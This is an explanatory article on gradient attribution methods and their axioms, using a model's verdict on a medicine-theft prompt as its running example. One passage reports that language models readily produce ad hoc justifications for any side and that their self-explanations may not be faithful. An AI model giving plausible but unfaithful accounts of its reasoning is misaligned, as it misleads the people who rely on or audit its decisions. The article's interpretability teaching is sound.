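# What gradient attributions can and cannot reveal about a language model's decision on a value-laden prompt

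## What would it mean to explain a moral answer by the words of the prompt?

A gradient attribution explains one output of a neural network by its input. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, it gives each word of the prompt a number that estimates how much that word contributed to the answer. The technique began in image recognition, where researchers computed how strongly each pixel affected the label a network chose for a picture, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues recount in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026). Others later adapted it to text. It takes little compute, and its result is easy to display as a heat map, a copy of the prompt with some words shaded more darkly than others.

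Such a display is appealing for value-laden prompts, whose answers depend on a moral, political or other preference judgment and not only on facts. If a model approves of a theft, one would like to know what in the description led to the approval. For example, a model may continue the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The sentence is short enough to follow word by word, and people can reasonably disagree about how it should end. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses it to introduce a study of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

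### From the prompt to the answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Stealing" might be split into "Ste" and "aling"). The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector for a token after each layer is called its hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks add the result of a calculation on that token's hidden state alone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps in full.

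The model computes its next word from the last token's final hidden state, here the one at "morally". By that point the vector contains whatever the attention heads have brought over from "Stealing", "dying" and the rest. Multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To study a choice between two answers, one can subtract one logit from the other:

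$$C = z_{\text{justified}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

This is the answer contrast. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities. At $C = 0$ the words are equally likely, at $C = 0.7$ "justified" is about twice as likely as "wrong", and below zero "wrong" is more likely. Comparing "justified" with a different word, such as "understandable", would pose a different question about the same prompt.

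A gradient measures how much an output changes per small change in the input. Suppose one of the numbers in the embedding of "dying" goes up by 0.01 and the answer contrast rises from 0.700 to 0.703. The gradient for that number is then 0.003 divided by 0.01, or 0.3. A single backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network in reverse, computes the gradient for every number of every token at once. Ferrando and colleagues describe these gradients as the model's sensitivity to each element of the input. An attribution method combines the thousands of values for each token into one number, the word score.

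The small change in this definition is a change to a vector, and moving the embedding of "dying" by 0.01 does not turn it into the embedding of "healthy" or any other word. A gradient therefore describes how the model responds very close to the prompt it received. It does not establish how the model would respond if the sentence were about a healthy child.

### Considerations and where they lie

People who ask why someone judged the theft justified expect to hear considerations, which are things that count for or against an answer. The term comes from the philosophy of action, where a normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). Considerations can conflict. For example, you have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny and a reason not to if it will embarrass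 someone, and what you ought to do depends on whether either reason outweighs the other.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes reasons that favour an action from reasons that explain it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing favoured it, since she was faithful. An attribution can at best provide an explanatory reason. Even a perfect one would explain only why the model ranked "justified" above "wrong", not whether stealing the medicine is justified.

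Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, such as the fact that the child is dying or that the owner will lose the medicine. A single word is not a fact, and which way it counts depends on the words around it. Changing "for" to "from" in "Stealing medicine for a dying child" makes "dying" and "child" part of a reason against the act. A heat map gives each word its own score, so it is poorly suited to showing this dependence. In the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that reading a heat map as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. Some moral philosophers have a similar worry about reasons. They hold that reasons do not simply add up, that their force varies with context, or that a grave reason, such as the fact that the act would take an innocent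 life, silences competing reasons rather than merely outweighing them.

A consideration can also be stated in the prompt, be inferred from it, or come from outside it. The example states that a child is dying. It does not state that somebody owned the medicine and has now lost it, or that the medicine would help, but a reader infers both from "stealing" and "medicine". The sentence does not settle how much a theft weighs against a life. If anything in the model settles that, it is in the parameters, the numbers that are learned in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. If two models receive this same sentence and one continues with "justified" and the other with "wrong", the words cannot explain the difference.

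Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked models and people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they matter, combine those reasons into a judgment, and name any further information they would want. Shading on a prompt resembles an answer to the first request. The case description has no words that stand for the weights, the reasons or how they are combined, and it leaves out the missing information, such as whether the thief could have bought the medicine.

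Attribution assigns scores only to tokens in the prompt. Some considerations are stated there, but the owner's loss is not. If it affected the answer, its effect would have to appear in the score for "Stealing", mixed with the word's other effects, or be spread over several tokens, or not appear. A large score on "Stealing" therefore doesn't show whether the owner's loss affected the answer. The prompt also has no token for how much theft matters relative to saving a life.

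### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can succeed in two ways that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg call it faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose an attribution map highlights "dying" and "child". Most readers would find it convincing, even if those words had played no part in the answer. A map that highlights "for" would look like a malfunction but could be faithful, because a model whose answers differ between stealing for a child and stealing from one must respond to that word.

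Jacovi and Goldberg invent a rigged system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations, so they accept correct answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from cases like this that human judgment of an explanation measures only its plausibility and should not be used to test its faithfulness. People who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation.

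The gap matters more when there is no agreed right answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation of a factual answer has a fair chance of being found out, because the model will sooner or later give answers that are demonstrably wrong, and someone will ask why. A verdict on the medicine theft can't be shown to be wrong in this way. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* that when moral answers are audited, the output does not show whether ethically relevant information carried the decision, and there may be no single correct answer to compare it with. Readers can then only compare the explanation with their own view of the case. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people judge the steps of an explanation by how well they fit what they already believe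 the right steps to be, whether or not they know the right answer. So shading on "dying child" will convince someone who thinks the theft justified and may seem sentimental to someone who thinks it wrong, but neither reaction is evidence about how the model reached its answer.

People who disagree about the theft can still agree that certain details are irrelevant to it. The philosopher Joshua May, speaking to the UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. With researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, May has proposed tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details of a case. Deceit, for instance, is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. If a model's verdict depended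 on the day of the week, that would be a defect whichever verdict one thinks is right. An explanation that revealed this defect would be valuable, but it would have to be faithful, because a merely plausible one would leave out the weekday.

One could also skip the gradients and ask the model for its reasons, but a good list of considerations is weak evidence that those considerations produced the verdict. In 2025 Kilov and colleagues found that several models did worse than people at picking out the relevant features of a case when irrelevant details surrounded them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a coauthor of that study, describes a later test on 1,000 cases in which such distractors did not stop the models from finding the relevant features. He considers moral sensitivity in written cases close to solved by that measure, but adds that current models easily generate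 ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests one cause, that training on human feedback may work against faithful self-explanation.

A gradient avoids this difficulty because it comes from the calculation that produced the answer, not from a text written about it, but that does not guarantee that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim that a method is inherently faithful needs checking like any other. They expect no method to be completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can test it only through indirect measures, and the results vary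 between tasks and models.

### Who would use them

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose from a fixed set of options, says that anyone about to rely on a decision or review it has reason to ask how easily a slight edit to the input would reverse it, and where in the text that edit would fall. An auditor who saw a high attribution score on "child" could replace the word with "man" or "prisoner" and record whether the verdict flipped. Some of the demand for explanations comes from the law. *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for judging creditworthiness. Legislators have since moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, according to the trade association Leaseurope's *New application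 dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

Model developers would use the same score to decide what to repair. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists word-level attributions among the tools that help developers trace errors and reduce bias. But in moral cases, a developer who learns that "child" moved the answer still has to decide whether it should have, because some people think a child's life has a special claim and others think age should make no difference.

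Users have other questions. According to *GFGE* (2026), a framework for combining explanation methods, an affected person may ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it. Before deciding how far to rely on a model's advice about the theft, someone might want to know whether the details about the owner affected the answer. Someone else may only want help thinking the case through, and a sensible list of considerations is useful for that even if it had no part in producing the answer. A developer needs to know what caused the answer, because if "child" did not affect the verdict, retraining the model to be less sensitive to that word will leave the real cause in place.

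## How is a gradient turned into a score for each word?

Computing word scores for the medicine prompt takes four steps. The analyst chooses one number in the model's output to explain, such as the answer contrast between "justified" and "wrong". The model reads the prompt in an ordinary forward pass, which produces that number, here called $F$. A backward pass then gives each token $i$, with embedding $x_i$, a gradient vector:

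$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient vector for each word is as long as the word's embedding, which has 4,096 entries in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. The last step is to reduce each vector to one score per word. Three formulas are common, and the choice between them can change which words appear to matter.

### Three formulas

The gradient norm measures how long the gradient vector is and ignores where it points. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries:

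$$S_{\text{norm}}(i) = \sum_d |g_{i,d}|$$

Here $d$ indexes the entries of the embedding. A large score means some small change to the token's embedding would change $F$ a lot. The score is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that favours "justified" from one that favours "wrong". Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their study with human users partly for this reason.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

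$$S_{\text{GI}}(i) = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_d g_{i,d}\, x_{i,d}$$

If $F$ is the answer contrast, a positive score means that slightly lengthening the token's embedding would push the model towards "justified", and a negative score means that it would push the model towards "wrong". Shrinking the embedding by one per cent lowers $F$ by about one per cent of the score. The full score is an extrapolation of how much $F$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same throughout.

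The two formulas can give very different scores for the same word. Suppose embeddings had three entries, "dying" had the embedding (2, −1, 0.5), and its gradient was (0.3, 0.4, −0.2). The gradient norm is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9. The products are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.1, so gradient times input is only 0.1. "Dying" could be one of the darkest words on one map and one of the palest on the other, even though both calculations are correct. The scores differ because gradient times input reflects only a change in the embedding's length, while the norm reflects changes in every direction. Adding the absolute values of the products would give a third score, 1.1.

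Both formulas use the gradient at the actual prompt and nowhere else. Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no information", and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$:

$$S_{\text{IG}}(i) = \sum_d (x_{i,d} - x'_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,d}}\, d\alpha$$

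As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the embeddings move together from their baseline values to their real values. With a baseline of all zeros, the usual choice for text in the 2017 paper, the formula becomes gradient times input, but with the average gradient along the path instead of the gradient at $\alpha = 1$.

An IG score is in the same units as $F$. A positive score means that moving the token from its baseline value to its real value raised $F$ along this path. The scores of all the tokens add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This property is called completeness, and it is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue for the method. Suppose the answer contrast is 0.7 for the medicine prompt and 0 for the baseline. The word scores then add up to 0.7, and a score of 0.35 on "child" is half of the total. If the model already leaned towards "justified" at the baseline, with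 a contrast of 0.4, the scores would add up to only 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero. For an answer contrast, this means the model finds the two answers about equally likely at the baseline.

### What happens when the gradient is zero

The reason for averaging along a path is saturation. A word can have a large effect on the output and still have no gradient, because the effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one input:

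$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At the baseline $x = 0$, the output is $1 - 1 = 0$. As $x$ increases, the output equals $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and $x$ is responsible for all of it because it is the only input. Yet the curve is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0. The gradient norm is also 0, and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

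IG gives the right total. A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it samples the gradient at several points and takes the average. Splitting the path from 0 to 2 into four equal steps and sampling the middle of each gives:

| Point on the path | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output.

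When there are few samples, their placement affects the score. The approximation in the 2017 paper samples the end of each step, here 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The curve has a corner at $x = 1$, where software commonly sets the slope of ReLU to zero. The gradients are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.5, half the correct value. With a hundred steps the same rule gives 0.98. The analyst can use completeness to check for this error by running the model at the input and at the baseline, then comparing the difference between the two outputs with the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the two within five per cent of each other, and they recommend adding steps when the gap is larger. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

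The same thing could happen in a moral prompt. If "dying" and "child" each pushed some internal quantity past the point where increasing it makes a difference, both words could have small gradients even though the verdict depended on them. A word with a small gradient may therefore have had no effect on the verdict, or its effect may have levelled off.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also deals with saturation, but without a path. It runs the model twice, once on the real prompt and once with the words under study masked, and replaces each slope in the backward pass with a secant, the slope of the straight line between the two runs. In the one-input example, the secant is $(1 - 0)/(2 - 0) = 0.5$, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 again gives 1. In a real network, the method applies a rule of this kind to each of the many operations in turn, working back from the output.

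Operations that multiply two changing quantities need a further convention for dividing the credit between them. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and part of that increase comes from both changes together. Liang and colleagues split this joint part equally, which credits 0.6 of the increase to the weight and 0.4 to the value. The resulting word scores add up to the measured difference between the two runs, but a different split would give different scores with the same total.

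### Choosing the output to explain

None of these formulas determines what $F$ should be. The logit of the model's answer, the obvious candidate, can give a word a high score even if the word doesn't favor that answer over the alternatives. Suppose a model continues "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong". The logit of "wrong" is high partly because of the theft, but also because "morally" is usually followed by an adjective. "Morally" also raises the logits of "justified", "acceptable" and "questionable". Even a word that raised every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount would get a high score, although it would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged.

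Yin and Neubig pointed out this problem and proposed the remedy that most later work uses. They borrowed the idea of contrastive explanation, which accounts for why one thing happened instead of another, from the philosophy of science. In their example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input on "barking" alone gives most of the credit to "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". But "from" would allow "crying" and "walking" equally well. When Yin and Neubig explained why the model chose "barking" over "crying", the word "dog" stood out, and when they explained why it chose "barking" over "walking", "stop" did.

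For the medicine prompt, the corresponding target is the answer contrast. The table shows how subtraction changes the scores, using invented IG values and a baseline where both logits are zero.

| Token | Score for "justified" | Score for "wrong" | Score for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| medicine | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| for | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
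| dying | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| child | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| is | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| morally | 4.3 | 4.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | 8.7 | 8.0 | +0.7 |

A map for "wrong" alone would give "morally" about half of the total and make the description of the act look almost irrelevant. Contrasting "wrong" with "justified" cancels nearly all of the credit for "morally", so "Stealing" stands out in one direction and "dying" and "child" in the other. "Morally" keeps a small score because the contrast removes only what the two answers share, and in this example the word helps "justified" slightly more than it helps "wrong".

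Subtracting also hides how a word affected each logit. "Dying" has a contrast score of +0.5 because it raised both logits, but raised "justified" by 0.5 more than "wrong". A word that left "justified" unchanged and lowered "wrong" by 0.5 would get the same score. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to look at the separate columns.

For gradient times input and IG, the contrast score always equals the difference between the two answers' scores, so the analyst can subtract before or after the backward pass. For the gradient norm, the analyst has to subtract before taking the norm. If a token's gradient is (3, 4) for one answer and (4, 3) for the other, both L1 norms are 7 and their difference is 0, but the gradient of the contrast is (−1, 1), which has an L1 norm of 2.

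Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences in which one known word decides which continuation is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping", for instance, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores generally matched these known words better than ordinary scores did, especially when the deciding word was far from the answer. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. In a separate study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version, so the contrast helped people predict the model only slightly. The grammatical test is hard to repeat for moral prompts because no rule identifies the deciding word in advance.

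The rival answer has to be chosen with care. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained models' mistakes by contrasting the wrong token with one that would have led to a correct answer. They also tried three other contrasts for each of 12 mistakes, and on average about 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. That is reassuring for tasks such as coding, where the alternatives are different ways of avoiding the same error. Moral words are less interchangeable, since many people would call the theft understandable without calling it justified. The prompt words that separate "justified" from "understandable" may therefore differ from those that separate "justified" from "wrong".

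Tan and colleagues also required a logit difference of more than 1, which means odds of more than about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the preferred token. One reason was that changing a model's numerical precision can shift logit differences by up to about 0.5. By their threshold, the contrast of 0.7 in the running example is too small to explain with any confidence. Cases where a model is nearly indifferent between two moral answers may be the most interesting to study, but the scores then divide up a logit difference not much larger than the error from rounding.

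### Probabilities, families of words and whole replies

Researchers often take the logarithm of an answer's probability as the target instead of a logit. Its gradient is itself a kind of contrast:

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{wrong}} = \nabla z_{\text{wrong}} - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so this target compares "wrong" with a probability-weighted average of everything the model might have written. A prompt word that raises all logits equally no longer gets credit, but one that favours adjectives in general still does, to the extent that the model gave probability to other kinds of words.

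This target shrinks word scores when the model is confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, a 2026 study of how to trace outputs back to training documents, shows that the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits shrinks in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer, while the gradient of the log-odds does not. The same algebra applies to word scores. If "justified" and "wrong" were the only possible answers, a word with a given effect on the contrast would have a third of that effect on the log-probability of "justified" at $p = 0.67$, and a hundredth of it at $p = 0.99$. The order of the words within one prompt would stay the same for the gradient norm and for gradient times input, but comparing prompts would be misleading because every word would seem to matter less where the model was most confident.

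A single pair of words can also be too narrow. A model might answer "Wrong", "wrong" or "unacceptable", and a contrast between two tokens leaves out the rest. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked models to rate patients' risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. They grouped the differently capitalised and tokenised forms of each answer into families $H$ and $L$ and explained the log-odds between them:

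$$F = \log \frac{\sum_{v \in H} p_v}{\sum_{v \in L} p_v}$$

The gradient of this target weights each word by its share of its family's probability. In a family containing only "justified", with a probability of 0.30, and "acceptable", with 0.10, "justified" would get three quarters of the weight. Different spellings of one word can safely be grouped, but grouping "permissible" with "admirable" would merge two different moral judgments, and the scores could not show which of them a word in the prompt supported.

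Liu and colleagues also multiplied gradients by hidden states from the middle of the network instead of the embeddings at its start. This changes what the score means. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "child" includes information from "dying" and "Stealing", so a high score there may not be due to the word "child". In the last layer, only the final token's hidden state affects the answer, so the other tokens' gradients are zero.

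Many replies to moral questions are whole sentences. For those, the target can be the log-probability of the complete reply, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term is the log-probability of one token of the reply, given the prompt $x$ and the reply up to that point. Liang and colleagues use this target in *DeltaTrace* and keep the text of the reply fixed while they mask words in the prompt. Their scores are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A word with a score of +0.7 accounts for a factor of about two in the reply's probability, and a word with a negative score made the reply less likely.

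This target covers the whole reply, not just the verdict. If the model wrote "Taking the medicine is justified, because a life matters more than property", the score for "medicine" in the prompt would include its effect on the probability of the same word in the reply. Only the word "justified" states the verdict. Liang and colleagues' formula also allows a narrower target, such as "justified" alone, with "Taking the medicine is" held fixed. The scores would then explain the verdict given that the model had already begun its reply with those words.

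For a fixed list of answer phrases, *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, applies gradient times input to the total log-probability of each phrase. Each token of the question then has one score per phrase. Subtracting one phrase's scores from another's contrasts the two. Because the log-probability is a sum over tokens, a longer phrase has more terms, and some of the difference may reflect wording.

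### What it costs and what to report

The gradient norm and gradient times input each need one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is. The answer contrast adds no passes, since the subtraction happens before the backward pass. IG needs a forward and a backward pass for every step along the path. Erasing one word at a time, the direct alternative to gradients, needs no backward pass, but it does need an extra forward pass for every token, or 300 extra passes for a 300-token prompt. *DeltaTrace* needs two forward passes and one backward pass, though its backward pass recomputes many intermediate results to save memory.

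In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient norm and gradient times input took 0.63 seconds per review, or about ten minutes for a thousand prompts at that speed. IG with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds, or just under two hours per thousand. Value zeroing, which blanks out tokens' representations one after another and measures the effect, took 45.2 seconds, or about twelve and a half hours per thousand. IG is therefore fast enough for most studies of moral prompts, although 16 steps is fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Access is a harder limit than time because all the gradient methods need the model's parameters. Outside researchers can apply them to open models such as Llama but not to models they can reach only through a company's interface.

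The same model and prompt can produce many different maps, so a map is hard to interpret without a record of the choices behind it. The most important choices are the target, including the exact rival answer, and, for IG, the baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists several possible baselines (zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text) and tells students always to justify their choice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token because its model learned during training to treat that token as missing information. Ordinary chatbots did not learn to do this.

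An analyst can also choose which tokens differ between the baseline and the prompt. Liang and colleagues mask only the words they want to explain, and a token that is the same in both runs scores zero. For the medicine prompt, an analyst could mask "Stealing medicine for a dying child" and keep "is morally". The scores would then show how the description of the act affected the verdict, given that the sentence was going to end in a moral judgment.

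The remaining details are arithmetic. For IG, they include the number of steps and the gap between the sum of the scores and the measured difference. For every method, they include how the analyst combined the entries of each vector. The scores keep their signs and their total only if the analyst adds the entries with their signs, and the same is true when joining "Ste" and "aling" into one word. Many heat maps also show rescaled scores. Tan and colleagues leave out special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text, and then divide by the largest remaining absolute score in the prompt. The darkest word on such a map may have had only a tiny effect, so readers need the original scores to tell which of two prompts had words with the larger effect.

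## What do the axioms guarantee?

If IG gives "medicine" a low score, the method may have failed, or the word may have had little effect on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experimental test they could think of distinguished these two cases from each other or from the odd effects of feeding a network a damaged input. They therefore began with axioms, properties they thought every attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

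### Six axioms

In the table, "entry" means one number in a token's embedding, because the axioms apply to the individual numbers a network receives.

| Axiom | What it requires | Why one would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one entry and the outputs differ, that entry gets a non-zero score. | Nothing else could have changed the output. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores. | Scores should not depend on incidental details of how someone built the network. |
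| Linearity | If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. | Where a model simply adds things up, the explanation should too. |
| Dummy | An entry that never affects the output gets a score of zero. | An input with no effect earns no credit. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two entries never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. | They play the same role. |
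| Completeness | The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. | The account leaves nothing out, and each score has a definite size and sign. |

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom because it is zero wherever the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, confirms that IG satisfies all six axioms as long as the function is smooth enough along the path.

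Implementation invariance is easy to violate. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ differ only in where they subtract the 1, and they give the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, an older method that uses secants much as *DeltaTrace* does, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. *DeltaTrace* can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

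Some of these guarantees rarely apply to prompts. Sensitivity covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in a single entry, but a prompt differs from a baseline of zeros in every entry of every token. Dummy covers only entries that have no effect, and almost every token has at least a tiny effect on a language model's answer. Symmetry hardly ever applies because word order matters, so exchanging the embeddings of "dying" and "child" changes the output. Completeness applies to every prompt, and so does linearity, which is why the scores for an answer contrast equal the difference between the scores for the two answers.

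### Why the scores add up

The proof of completeness takes two lines. Let $G(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$ be the output at the point $\alpha$ of the way along the path. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$\frac{dG}{d\alpha} = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha = \sum_j S_{\text{IG}}(j)$$

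Each small step along the path changes the output, and that change is a sum with one term per input entry. IG credits each term to its entry. Once the path reaches the real input, the credits add up to the total change in the output.

The argument needs the slopes to exist at almost every point on the path. A few corners don't affect it, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a case where it fails. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the two inputs are equal at every point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slopes are undefined at all of these points, so IG has no value.

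Completeness alone is a weak requirement. A method could satisfy it by assigning the medicine prompt's full 0.7 to the first token and zero to the rest, or by dividing the 0.7 equally among all the tokens. IG's advantage over these methods must come from the other axioms.

### Is integrated gradients the only method that qualifies?

The proof does not require a straight path. Any path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the correct total, but different paths can divide that total differently. Take $F = x_1 x_2$, which rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). If $x_1$ moves first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to move, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to $x_1$.

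In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is the natural choice. They claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. The claim about path methods came from economics, where Eric Friedman had proved a similar theorem about dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. IG corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

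Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not carry over from cost sharing to neural networks. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the bill and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative scores have to be allowed, which also allows paths that reverse direction. Such a path satisfies all four axioms, but for $x_1 x_2$, one that raises $x_1$ while $x_2$ is 0 and lowers it for a while when $x_2$ is 1 can give $x_1$ a negative score, even though raising $x_1$ never reduces the output. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the entries move from the baseline towards their real values. The only methods that satisfy all five axioms are averages over paths on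 which no entry reverses direction.

The claim about symmetry also needed correcting. Symmetry constrains a path only when two entries have equal values, so in 2021 Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas constructed other paths that are straight in those cases and curved in the rest. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn ruled out these paths by requiring the scores to stay the same under a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only IG satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

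The restriction to a single path matters because averaging over several paths allows a well-known alternative, the Shapley value. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when that input is switched from its baseline to its real value, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time. The popular tool SHAP is built on it. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole output to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who chose this example, called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

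Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also found sets of axioms that only IG satisfies among a much wider range of methods, but each set includes a requirement that a critic could reject. One set requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's credit must be proportional to its size. That is reasonable for investors who share a profit, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for explaining a model. They think there is probably no single best method. Researchers also keep proposing other paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces IG's straight line and keeps every axiom except possibly symmetry, while *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) chooses paths that follow known dependencies between the inputs and gives up one axiom. Two analysts could therefore produce different attribution maps for the medicine prompt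 and justify them with nearly the same axioms.

### When one fact depends on another

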